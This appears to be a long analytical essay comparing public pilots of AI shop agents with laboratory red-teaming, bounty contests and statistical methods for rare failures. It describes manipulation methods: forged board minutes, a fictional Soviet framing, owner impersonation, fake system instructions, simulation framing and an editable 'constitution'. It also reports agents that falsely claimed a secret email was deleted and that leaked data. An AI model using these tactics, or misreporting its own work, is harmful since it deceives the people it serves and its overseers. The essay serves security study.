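It is less convincing about the bank balances. The built-in prompts pushed the model to start a conversation, and the model said something false. A better model with nothing to report could have stayed silent or asked how the fishing was going, so improving either the prompts or the model might have prevented the message. We can't attribute Robb's case to either one without knowing what he had authorized and what produced the false reply.

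Internal evaluation includes tests of the complete system, so blaming the integration does not excuse the lack of a test either. Every test in the table's last column could have been run before release, without involving the public. The tests require someone to think of ordinary circumstances, such as a traveller who has already flown or a seller who is out for the evening, but they do not require a clever attacker.

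Who should run these tests is less obvious when one company makes the model and another deploys it. A model developer can't check the refund rules of every airline that might use its product, and an airline may assume that the developer has already tested the model thoroughly. The developer's good results are then accurate, but they cover only the model, and nobody has tested how it handles the airline's rules. Responsibility isn't divided this way for Muse, because Meta built the agent, wrote the prompts and decided which permissions to request.

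## How ordinary users' attacks differ from laboratory attacks

Air Canada's chatbot and Matt Robb's agent failed without anyone attacking them, but many of the people who emptied Andon Labs' vending machines did so deliberately. Three of their attacks best show how their methods differed from those of the professionals and programs that attack agents for a developer.

### A fictional setting

Katherine Long, the reporter who sent the newsroom's first agent more than 140 messages, falsely told it that it had been a Soviet vending machine. The Wall Street Journal reports that her story placed the machine in the basement of Moscow State University, and that the agent called the resulting giveaway an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All".

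An agent told to make a profit has an obvious reason to refuse a plain request for free snacks. But a user can start by telling it a story about a Soviet basement, without asking for anything. Once the agent accepts that it serves Soviet workers, giving away goods seems like part of its job.

The agent's giveaway was supposed to be temporary, but it stopped charging altogether after accepting a company rule that Rob Barry had invented. The rule was about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and even a real breach of privacy would not justify giving away snacks. Barry needed far less effort than Long, perhaps because her story was already in the agent's history.

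### A forged board

The newsroom's second agent had a supervisor, so Long attacked the supervisor's authority. Her papers, which the *Journal* calls obviously AI-generated, did three things:

- A PDF described the shop as a public-benefit corporation, a type of company that can pursue other aims besides profit. Its mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's staff, which gave the agents a reason to stop putting profit first.
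- Minutes of a board meeting named people in the Slack channel as board members, which put somebody above the supervisor.
- The minutes then had this board suspend the supervisor's authority and all sales for profit.

The supervisor was there to refuse bad deals, but the forged papers were about whether it was still in charge. It demanded confirmation from a board member, which was little protection because the forged minutes were the only evidence of who the board members were, and they named Long's colleagues. The agents would have done better to ask Andon Labs, which had set up the business.

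### Credit at fifty to one

The third attack involved no lies. One of Andon Labs' office agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4, had announced a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1. A customer whom Andon Labs calls Mark found nothing he wanted in stock and asked to buy credit for later. The agent offered him $50 of credit for $1.

A second customer, Ben, asked for a thousand of these $50 credits for $1,000. The agent at first took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have been a fair exchange. When Ben asked it to check its maths, it multiplied $50 by 1,000, agreed to give him $50,000 of credit, and called the sale an incredible investment. It then let him use some of that credit to pay for the purchase.

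| Step | Ben's remaining credit |
|---|---|
| The agent grants 1,000 credits of $50 | $50,000 |
| Ben uses credit to pay the $1,000 price | $49,000 |
| Ben uses credit to pay for $13 of other orders | $48,987 |

Andon Labs puts the direct loss at $49,000. The loss would have been the same if Ben had paid in cash, because the shop would have gained $1,000 and owed $50,000. Ben paid with credit, so he didn't have to spend the $1,000, but the agent later described it as a "major cash injection" in an alert to Andon Labs. In the same alert, the agent estimated that the Happy Hour orders would cost the shop about $493,345 and bring in $40 of revenue.

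One customer had also asked the agent to include a trust score and a business score for the customer in every message. Ben got ten out of ten on both as the deal got worse. Andon Labs thinks the agent focused far more on these scores than on profit.

The attacks needed quite different resources:

| Attack | Time | Local knowledge | People | Documents the agent could not check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
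| Soviet machine, then invented rule | Hours for the story, much less for the rule | Little | Two, one after the other | None |
| Forged board | Some preparation | Who was in the channel and who supervised whom | One, who named colleagues as board members | A company document and minutes |
| Store credit | A few messages | The current promotion | At least two | None |

Before release, developers could have tested for the general weakness behind Ben's attack by checking whether the agent ever sells credit for less than its face value. They could not have tested for the exact attack, because it used an offer that the agent made up later.

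### Twenty researchers and six agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents that were already running. The agents used the open-source agent software OpenClaw. Four ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account, a memory that lasted between conversations, and access to the chat service Discord. Each also had an owner, and no one else was supposed to have authority over it. The paper describes eleven cases in which something went wrong.

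The agents did most of what strangers asked if it looked harmless. One researcher accused an agent of a privacy breach, said time was running out, and asked for a list of recent emails in a precise format. The agent sent him records of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and later the full text of nine. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number that the researchers had planted in an email. When a researcher asked for the whole email instead, the agent sent it with the number included.

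A researcher also impersonated an agent's owner by changing his Discord display name to the owner's. In the channel where they had already been talking, the agent noticed that the user ID was wrong. In a new private channel, it had no record of its earlier suspicions and accepted the name. The researcher then got it to delete its memory files and give him administrative access. Customers at Andon Labs' machines had used much the same fault in Slack to order cheap MacBooks, but the researcher took over the agent itself. In a later test, a researcher posing as the owner got the agent to email a made-up accusation against a named person to all its contacts.

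The agents also reported work they had not done. One had no tool for deleting an email that contained a secret, so it reset its own email program and said the secret was gone. Its owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website. The same agent had published six researchers' names without asking them. One of the six rejected every apology and kept demanding more, until the agent agreed to leave the server. The agent said more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, but it continued to reply. This attack worked partly because the complaint was justified, and an agent trained to refuse malicious requests may handle justified complaints less well.

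In the case most like Long's forged board, a researcher offered to help an agent write a constitution for their Discord server. The agent saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher, who could still edit it, added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in special ways. The agent followed them, and on one holiday it tried to get other agents to shut down. Both attackers invented an institution and then gave orders in its name, but the constitution was more dangerous because the researcher could change it after the agent had accepted it.

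Shapira and colleagues also describe five cases in which the agents resisted manipulation. An agent refused to spread instructions hidden in encoded text or in an image, and it rejected more than fourteen variations of fake administrator commands. Other agents refused to forge an email's sender or edit stored emails directly. Two agents rejected a message claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts, but this defence was weaker than it looked because they checked the claim by asking the account that might have been stolen. In the fifth case, one agent warned another that a researcher was making the same suspicious requests of both.

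Attacks that resembled everyday requests generally succeeded, while those that looked technical generally failed. This pattern is suggestive, but the study can't be used to calculate success rates, because the researchers set out to show that failures exist, did not document every failed attempt, and ran different attacks on agents with different models. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one thought of using a private channel.

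The participants were experts, so the study is better evidence about live settings than about ordinary users. They exploited old emails, a memory that anyone could add to, private channels and an absent owner. A benchmark that starts each conversation from scratch has few of these to exploit.

### Prize competitions

Public competitions attract far more attackers, and the organizers count the attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition that the security firm Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Participants attacked simulated agents directly, or indirectly through material the agents read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition that allowed only indirect attacks. To win, attackers also had to keep the agent's final answer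 from revealing what the agent had done.

| | Agent Red Teaming Challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In both competitions, a little over 3% of attempts succeeded, but success rates varied widely by model and type of attack. In the later competition, they ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the earlier one, the per-session success rate was 27.1% for indirect attacks and 5.7% for direct ones. The shops' customers mostly attacked through direct conversation, which seems to be the harder route.

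Contestants relied heavily on technical disguises. In the 2025 challenge, they often made their text look like new system instructions, the model's own reasoning, or the start of a new session. Fake reasoning was also the most successful strategy in the later competition, where it worked in 4.3% of the attempts that used it. Telling the agent to stop its safety checks worked in 4.1%, and promising rewards or threatening punishment worked in 4.0%. Promises and threats are social pressure, so the attacks don't divide cleanly into technical and social ones.

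A technical disguise exploits how a model reads text, which changes little whether the model is deployed in a hospital or a shop. Such attacks can therefore carry over from one agent to another. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks and tried them on every model they tested. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models, depending on the model. No attack that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A developer who tests a strong model with attacks collected from a weak one will overestimate how well the strong model resists attack.

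In the attack that spread furthest, the attacker told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a fake control panel. With small changes, this worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. It closely resembles Long's Soviet basement attack, but it fits in a single message and contains no local details. Her forged minutes would be harder to reuse because they named people in one Slack channel, so someone in another office could copy the plan but would have to rewrite the documents.

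The same persuasive tactics can work against agents in different businesses, even when AI agents write the attacks. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a contest, run with the University of California, Berkeley, in which AI agents attacked other agents in 21 scenarios. Many of the 1,433 winning attacks used the same rhetorical tactics in quite different lines of work.

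The rules of a red-teaming competition limit which attacks it can find, though the US standards agency NIST, which collaborated on the Arena study, calls such competitions a "unique way" to assess security under attack. In the Arena, contestants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which made their task easier than a criminal's. But they had only one turn, so they could not respond to the agent's objections and try again in the same conversation. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks, and that bound does not cover what somebody could do with 140 messages.

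The competitions are getting closer to real products. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the Arena between late 2025 and August 2026, and describes a new three-week public bounty for attacks on production agent software. The bounty includes the real scaffold but lacks the colleagues, old promises and current promotions that attackers used in the shops.

A live agent can also withstand attacks from many people. Fernando Irarrázaval challenged the public to get a secret out of his OpenClaw agent by email. Willison (2026) reports that 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and nobody succeeded, although the challenge cost $500 in model usage and Google suspended the account because it received so many emails. When somebody congratulated the agent on the attention it was getting online, it replied that this could be an attempt to build rapport.

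The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, the same model as two of the agents Shapira and colleagues tested, but its job was much easier to defend. Its instructions named the secret file and told it not to reveal the contents in response to an email. An agent that guards a secret can refuse everyone, but one that runs a shop has to grant some refunds and discounts, so it must tell good requests from bad ones. The participants also sent an average of only three emails each. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026) considers a patient attacker who exchanges twenty emails with the agent more dangerous than one who sends twenty variations at once.

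### People against a search program

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) compared human contestants with an automated attacker as part of a test of twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each defence and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

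One of its methods was a search program. A language model proposed hostile text, the program tried it on the agent and scored the result, and the model used the score to write better versions. More than 500 people also entered a competition to attack some of the same defences, and the top seven shared $14,600 in prizes.

The people and the program had 29 scenarios in common. In each one, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69%, with up to 800 tries per scenario. A fixed set of known attacks succeeded in none. But this compares hundreds of people with a single run of one program. Nasr and colleagues point out that the program's results varied widely between runs, so several runs would probably have done better.

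Individual contestants had less of an advantage over the program than the crowd did. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios, and only one of them beat the program, by a small margin, succeeding in 75% of the scenarios. The comparison is rough because, as Nasr and colleagues note, people put more effort into some scenarios than others. It is fair to conclude that the crowd found weaknesses that one search run missed, but not that a typical person is a better attacker than the program.

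Most submissions from the crowd also failed. Only about 1% to 2% of human submissions succeeded against GPT-5 with MELON, one of the defences. The crowd's perfect score therefore depended on many people trying and on some of them being very good.

### Imitating a dishonest customer

Neither the contestants nor the search program had to behave like a customer who wants an undeserved refund. Two laboratory projects have imitated such customers. One of the two papers, *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025), describes an automated attacker that is given a company's policy and plans its persuasion around the rules. In customer-service tests, it did better than conventional methods such as emotional manipulation. Laboratories can therefore find attacks based on a business's own rules if they give the attacker those rules.

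*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) hides the agent's internal policy from the attacker because real customers usually can't read it. In a simulated online shop, the model GPT-5.6 Sol plays a customer who has a plausible story and wants something the policy explicitly prohibits. After each refusal, the customer tries prepared tactics such as urgency, an appeal to a manager, or a claim that another employee has already approved the request. The researchers compared this customer with one who had the same goal and facts but no prepared tactics. They also tested a version in which the customer first asks for something legitimate.

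| Model | Failures without prepared tactics | With a story and tactics | With an honest request first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.8% | 28.2% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.3% | 33.6% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.2% | 36.0% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.0% | 42.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.8% | 47.1% | 63.9% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 22.9% | 48.4% | 63.7% |

These rates overstate how often the fraud succeeded. After giving up on the fraud, the customer often asks for something the policy allows, and the test also counts a failure if the agent doesn't provide it. Still, stories and persistence worked better than generic persuasion on every model, which fits what happened in the newsroom.

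More surprisingly, starting with an honest request raised the failure rate by 17 percentage points on average. In one example, a customer has the agent name a registered person to collect an order, then asks it to reissue a gift card to a new email address, which the first request does not authorize. Resending the full policy to two of the models just before the attack did not help.

Hashemi Rad and colleagues compared conversations of similar length on two models. The agents failed 57.2% of the time after an honest request and 39.9% of the time without one, so length alone can't explain the difference. This bears on the suggestion that the newsroom's agent lost track of its goals because its context window had filled up. Long's 140 messages may have worked partly by making her a familiar and apparently reasonable user, although none of these tests ran for nearly as long.

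Hashemi Rad and colleagues still had to write the 17 original attacks by hand before programs could make more by changing the names, orders and tone. Unlike journalists trying to get a free PlayStation, the simulated customer also sometimes refused to play a dishonest person, and the researchers had to discard those runs.

### Is the public more creative?

The evidence is mixed on whether ordinary people think of attacks that no laboratory would, as defenders of public pilots sometimes say. The answer depends on what counts as creative.

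Few attackers in any of these studies were creative in the sense of inventing a new strategy. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy in their program's attacks. Researchers had known for years about two of the three most successful strategies in the Arena. Long's board and Barry's rule both relied on false authority, which swindlers used long before computers. The search program also produced an attack that used false authority, in the form of a fake new company policy requiring the agent to delete a file whenever somebody moved a meeting.

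Creativity also varies greatly among attackers. Dziemian and colleagues found five attack templates that worked across several scenarios, and for four of them a single contestant had written every example. A pilot with a thousand visitors may not include anyone that inventive.

Ordinary users have two advantages. They know things about the business that outsiders don't, such as who works there, what the agent promised yesterday and which rules sound plausible. They also choose their own goals. Contest organisers decide what an attacker should try to obtain, so a contestant has no reason to notice that a promotion on snacks can be exploited for profit. Ben noticed because he was in the shop when it happened.

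Some of the apparent difference comes from the rules of the competitions. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, longer attacks scored fewer points, and the shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200. A contestant trying to win would not have written Long's story. The shops' customers, by contrast, could chat for as long as they liked but seldom controlled a web page or tool that the agent would read.

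Published accounts of pilots may also exaggerate how much attackers rely on social manipulation. Andon Labs says people usually tried to fool each of its office agents several times a day. Many of these people worked at AI companies and probably knew the technical tricks. The firm's report describes only a few of their attempts, and a failed attack using fake system commands is less interesting to report than an attempt to get a Cybertruck for $1.

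No study has yet directly compared the public with laboratory attackers. The contestants who were compared with the search program were competing for prizes, Shapira and colleagues recruited AI researchers, and Hashemi Rad and colleagues simulated the customer. The shops had real customers, but nobody tested the same agents with an automated attacker. The claim that pilots find different attacks therefore rests on comparisons between different agents, with different models and rules.

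A fair test would give customers and a red team identical copies of a running shop and its history, equal time, and the freedom to choose their own goals. A developer can get part of the benefit with less effort by having the red team spend a week as the shop's customers before attacking, reading its promotions and learning who is in charge.

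## What attackers gain, and how many attackers it takes

A red team that spent a week as the shop's customers would learn its promotions, but it would be paid the same whether or not it got free snacks. What people stand to gain affects which failures they look for, how long they keep trying and whether they tell anyone afterwards.

### What each group wants

| Group | Gain | Risk | Tends to find | Tends to leave unexplored |
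|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid red teamers | A fee or salary | Little, since the developer invited them | Harms on the developer's list | Harms that nobody listed |
| Prize contestants | Money for reaching a set goal | Their time, and sometimes a fee per attempt | Difficult breaches with a large prize | Anything the rules don't pay for |
| Staff | Fun and small bargains | Little, since they know the operators | Odd requests and bad deals | Anything that would seriously hurt a colleague |
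| Journalists | A story | Their reputation, if they get it wrong | Vivid failures that happen before the deadline | Slow losses and dull errors |
| Customers after free goods | The goods | A refusal or a closed account | Loopholes in discounts and refunds | Leaks and sabotage, which give them nothing to take home |
| Fraudsters | Money, preferably more than once | Prosecution | Thefts that they can repeat quietly | Anything that doesn't pay |

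These are only tendencies, and one person can belong in two rows. The newsroom reporters, for example, got free goods as well as a story.

Staff probably try the oddest things. Anthropic reports that some of its employees tried to make money by buying gold bars from the shop agent below market price, and others persuaded it to end every message with a particular emoji. No contest would have paid for the emoji, but letting customers dictate an agent's messages can matter, as it did with the trust scores in the store-credit case.

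Fraudsters are the group least likely to target a small pilot. A customer who wants a free can of cola stops after getting one, but a fraudster who finds a refund trick will repeat it, keep quiet and look for the agent with the most money behind it. A shop that starts with $1,000 offers a professional little to steal, and anyone who finds a serious flaw during a pilot has a good reason to save it for the general release. A pilot without fraud is therefore weak evidence that the released product will be free of it.

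A flaw in ordinary software can already be worth more to a criminal than to the company that made the software. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes brokers who buy flaws and may resell them to people who want to exploit them.

### What a larger prize buys

Companies compete with those brokers by offering bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws to them. Wang and colleagues, who work at Google, used the company's internal records to study what happened when it raised its rewards. In July 2024 Google increased the top reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010, while leaving rewards for the least sensitive systems unchanged.

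Researchers in the programme went from finding about 37 flaws a month to about 50. The increase was much larger for the most sensitive systems, where they had found six flaws in the previous 18 months and found 20 in the next six months. Wang and colleagues express this as an elasticity, the percentage change in flaws found divided by the percentage change in the average reward. It was about 0.2 for all flaws, so doubling the rewards would bring in only a fifth more. For the most sensitive systems it was about 7, though with so few flaws the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 32. Part of the rise may be due to a separate cloud programme that Google launched that October.

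The higher rewards barely changed the number of newcomers, but a few newcomers were very productive, and researchers already taking part turned to the better-paid flaws. This suggests that a large prize is a good way for an AI developer to direct skilled people at a target, though the developer still has to specify the target.

### Why attackers get tired

Even well-paid attackers find fewer bugs as a programme ages. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public bug bounty programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs them for other organisations. The number of bugs found per week usually peaked within weeks of launch, then fell roughly as t^−0.4, where t is the number of weeks since launch. On that curve, attackers find about a fifth as many bugs in a programme's 52nd week as in its first.

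Each researcher could expect to find only a limited number of flaws in any one programme. In the model that Maillart and colleagues fitted, a researcher's total reward after k finds grows as k^1.40, but the chance of getting that far falls as k^−1.85. Their product, the expected payoff, falls as k^−0.45. A researcher does better to move to a new programme, where the easy flaws are still there, and each new launch reduced reports to existing programmes by one or two a month.

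Adding people worked better than keeping the same ones. Total finds grew as the number of researchers to the power of 1.10, so twice as many researchers would find about 2.1 times as many flaws. Maillart and colleagues think this is because each person brings a different mix of skills and habits of mind. They advise programmes to focus on recruiting newcomers rather than retaining people who have already done well. But the extra people may not have caused the extra finds, since a programme with many easy flaws will also attract more people.

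*On Bounties and Boffins* (2019), by the security firm Trail of Bits, suggests that having many participants isn't enough. In its data from HackerOne and Facebook, the 7% of participants with ten or more finds earned 1,622 bounties, or 39% of the total, while the other 93% earned 2,523. The advice about newcomers still holds, because a newcomer may turn out to be one of the 7%, as happened at Google.

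The same fatigue seems to have set in at Anthropic's office, where an AI shopkeeper had started to seem normal after many months. Anthropic suspected that the novelty was wearing off and called in the newsroom as "reinforcements", which brought in people who were new to the shopkeeper.

An agent's record is hard to interpret when customers tire of trying to trick it, because the shop's losses depend on the number of attempts as well as the share that succeed. If customers try 50 tricks a week, 10% of the tricks work and each success costs $20, the shop loses $100 a week. If the customers get bored and try only 15, it loses $30. Losses fall by 70% even though the agent is as easy to fool as before.

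Anthropic published the shop's profits over time but not the number of attempted attacks, so part of the agent's apparent improvement may reflect fewer attacks. Some of the improvement was probably real, since the supervising agent was still refusing requests for leniency and the shop kept better records. Anthropic also says staff stopped pressing for deals largely because they had moved on to other tricks, and a fall in discounts would not show whether those tricks worked.

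Prize money does not prevent fatigue either. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a public contest to make a payment agent at a simulated bank send money to people its policy did not allow. The contest offered $6,500 in prizes and ran from March to August 2026. Contestants made 4,371 attacks, 4,272 of them in the first week. Only 99 came after that, although the largest prize, $5,000, was still unclaimed. The organisers could truthfully say that nobody won it in months of public testing, but nearly all the attacks behind that claim came in the first week.

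### A game with a price on every attempt

Freysa, a game that opened on 22 November 2024, charged players to send messages to an AI agent of the same name. The agent controlled a pool of cryptocurrency and had firm instructions never to release it, but anyone who persuaded it to do so could keep the money. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), the first message cost $10, each later one cost 0.78% more than the last, and 70% of the fees went into the pool. After 482 messages from 195 players, a player won $47,316.

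At those prices, 482 messages would have cost about $53,000 and put about $37,000 into the pool, roughly $10,000 less than the prize. The rest probably came from somewhere else, such as starting money or a rise in the value of the cryptocurrency.

By the end, a message cost about $445 (Willison, in *0xfreysa/agent*, gives the last price as $444.36, and The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* gives $449.22). At that price, a message was worth sending only if it had at least a 0.9% chance of winning, which discourages casual attempts and favours people who prepare. Freysa's instructions and source code were public, so a player could have rehearsed on a private copy for very little money and then paid for one good attempt. The 482 paid messages may therefore be a small part of the work that went into beating the agent.

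Some players posed as security auditors or appealed for Freysa's trust, but failed. The winner convinced the agent that its function for releasing money was for receiving it, then offered to donate $100.

The single prize also left most of the agent's possible failures unexplored. Nobody had a financial reason to make it insult people or reveal another player's details. The game ended with the first success, so nobody looked for a second attack that worked.

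### How many trials find a rare failure

Even when nobody is attacking, a mistake is more likely to appear as the number of interactions grows. If an agent makes a certain mistake with probability p in each interaction, and the interactions are independent, the chance that it avoids the mistake in all n of them is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the mistake at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

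For a mistake that happens once in 2,000 interactions, the formula gives:

| Interactions | Example | Chance of seeing the mistake | Average number of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | An internal test | 39% | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | A pilot | 99% | 5 |
| 10 million | A general release | Practically 100% | 5,000 |

The internal test will probably miss a mistake that the pilot will almost certainly find, even if the pilot's users are no more inventive than the testers. A developer could get the same 99% chance of finding it by simulating 10,000 interactions, provided the mistake can happen in the simulation.

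A test with no failures in n trials still puts an upper limit on p. We can set the limit at the value of p that would produce a clean result only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no failures in 1,000 trials, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, and at that rate ten million interactions would produce 30,000 failures.

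The n in these formulas must count independent trials, which are often far fewer than they seem. After the payment contest, Uchibeke replayed the contestants' attacks on 14 models, with and without a separate program that checked each payment against the policy before letting it through. At the three contest levels where the agent was allowed to pay only approved recipients, the program stopped every forbidden transfer in 69,297 runs. With that number as n, the rule of three would put the limit at about 0.004%. But all those runs reused attacks from 790 contest sessions, so Uchibeke uses 790 as n and gets 0.38%, nearly 90 times as high.

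This caution is necessary because, without the checking program, attacks from only two of the 790 sessions caused half of the models' 140 forbidden transfers. With half as many sessions, there would have been about a one-in-four chance of missing both.

The one successful attack on Freysa in 482 messages is also hard to turn into a success rate, because the game ended at the first win. Even if every message had been equally likely to work, a first win on the 482nd would be consistent with any rate from about 0.005% to 0.8%.

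### Where the formula breaks

The formula works better for accidents than for attacks. An agent that sometimes loses an order will do so at roughly the same rate next week, unless somebody changes the agent or it gets busier. But an attacker who has failed fifty times will write a different message next time, and attackers also learn from one another.

*What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) measured how often people copy attacks, using records from the online game Tensor Trust. Players wrote instructions for a language model guarding their virtual bank account and tried to get past the models guarding other players' accounts. They could read every attack on their own account. When an attack broke a player's defence, that player used it on somebody else within a week 10.0% of the time. The figure was 0.03% for comparable attacks that were circulating at the same time but had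 not reached the player. Players hardly ever reused attacks that had nearly worked. Among successful hijacks, 23.2% used a text that the attacker had earlier received from someone else.

Victims who returned within a week of a breach also changed their defence in 78% of cases, after which similar attacks succeeded 24.5 percentage points less often, relative to other players. The failure rate therefore both rose and fell during the game, whereas the formula assumes it is constant. Copying was unusually easy because the game displayed the full text of each attack and rewarded players for attacking. But someone who gets a free PlayStation in an office is also likely to tell colleagues how.

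When attackers copy each other's successful tricks, failures arrive in bursts. Suppose the average rate is still one failure in 2,000 interactions, but people use each successful trick ten times in quick succession. A pilot of 10,000 interactions would then have half a burst on average instead of five separate failures, and the chance of any failure during the pilot would drop from 99% to 39%. A pilot with no failures could therefore be followed by many within a week.

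Attackers also choose where to attack. Once the office agent had announced that everything cost $1, anyone who noticed the store-credit loophole could probably have used it on the first or second try. Reusing attacks that have worked before is similarly quick. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that most agents broke nearly every tested rule within about 10 to 100 attempts when tested with a selection of successful attacks from the 2025 competition. An average failure rate is of little use to an operator facing such attackers. It would be more useful to know how long a determined person needs to find the first flaw and how much money that flaw is then worth.

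### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

A developer can learn more from a small test by measuring how close each harmless answer came to being harmful. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so one request for instructions for making poison might work once in a thousand tries, and another once in a billion. A test that asks each question once will probably record both as safe.

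Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a particular query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. If the first query has probability p₁, the second p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one failure in n queries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This is the earlier formula without the assumption that every query is equally risky. Much of the risk often comes from the few worst queries, so Jones and colleagues forecast how bad the worst query will be in a much larger set:

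1. They measure the elicitation probability p of each query in a small set, for example 1,000 queries.
2. They convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest scores.
3. They plot each of those scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. The mathematics of extreme values suggests that the points should lie close to a straight line.
4. They extend the line to rarer queries, such as the worst one in 100,000.

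They tried this on queries another model had written to extract information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. The errors also tended to overestimate the risk, which is safer than underestimating it. Across all the sizes they tested, the method underestimated the risk of the worst query in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

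A developer can use a forecast that may be wrong by a factor of ten to anticipate trouble, but not to decide how much money to set aside for refunds. The line was also fitted to only ten points, and the queries were single questions, with no agent acting over many steps.

The main limitation is that later queries have to resemble the ones in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt. Katherine Long's hundredth message to the vending machine depended on its replies to the first 99, so no sample of opening messages could have included it. Pilots can partly help. Jones and colleagues suggest collecting realistic queries from small beta tests. They also suggest monitoring the highest elicitation probability during a release for warning that failures are getting closer.

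Measuring very small probabilities takes a great many repetitions. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to estimate them by sampling a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. These estimates could go into forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues. But the method needs access to the model's internals, which most companies that rent a model from a developer do not have.

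### Who decides which failures to publish

The people who run tests and pilots have motives too, and they usually choose what the public gets to read. Anthropic has told many embarrassing stories about its shop. These stories do the company little harm, because the shop is not a product and few customers choose a language model based on such mistakes. They also support Anthropic's view that agents need better guardrails. A bank whose agent had revealed customers' balances would be much less likely to publicize it. Air Canada did not explain its chatbot even to a tribunal.

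Andon Labs anonymises the conversations in its safety report and leaves out messages it considers irrelevant. The report shows a handful of attempts to fool the agent, but even two attempts a day at each of the company's seven machines would add up to more than 400 a month. The examples are a reasonable way to show what can go wrong, but readers can't calculate a failure rate from them.

People who publish a defence have a reason to stop testing while the results still look good. Spotlighting, for example, marks the text that an agent should trust. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, as few as 1% of a benchmark's standard attacks got past it, compared with more than 95% of attacks adapted to it. But these researchers also had a reason to want the defences to fail, and for each one they chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to succeed. Their results are good evidence that these defences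 can fail, but a poor guide to how often they would fail against ordinary criminals.

Uchibeke works for APort, the company behind the program that checked the payments. The study mainly measures transfers to forbidden recipients, which are exactly what the program blocks, so a result of zero is not very surprising. The program let 25,370 other payments through, and the study does not assess whether they were legitimate. The main result would not include a fraudster who got a refund sent to an approved account. Uchibeke acknowledges this openly, uses the less flattering limit of 0.38%, and provides the data so others can check the count.

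Other publishers could make their results much easier to judge by reporting how many people tried to break the agent, how many attempts they made each week and how the publisher picked its examples. None of the accounts of the shops includes all three, and the Freysa game has a better public record of its attackers than any of the shops.

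## From a single incident to a measured failure rate

Gemini's broadcast of a Nazi marching song on its radio station showed that an AI presenter could make that mistake, but not whether it would play the song every time a listener asked or once in fifty requests. An operator would want to know how often it happens, because a constant fault is a reason to change the model, while a rare one might only need a better filter.

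In *Vending-Bench*, a conference talk about Andon Labs' experiments, Lukas Petersson (2026) calls this the "N=1 problem". The firm can't run a million radio stations to see how often each model would play the song. It also can't keep conditions constant at a real business while it compares models. Its café lost about $6,000 under Gemini, before fixed costs, and seemed to do a little better under GPT-5.5, but the launch publicity had faded by then.

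A failure rate also needs a denominator, the number of times the failure could have happened, and accounts of pilots rarely give one. Petersson shows the email in which the café's agent told a customer how to claim a 99% discount, but doesn't say how many customers made up a discount and didn't get it.

Even a company with complete records has to decide which occasions to count in a failure rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models got into other organisations' computer systems during security tests that a configuration error had connected to the internet. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 test transcripts in which it believed the model could have had internet access. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further cases as serious as the four. Three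 cases in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower only because most of the added transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the failure could hardly have happened in them.

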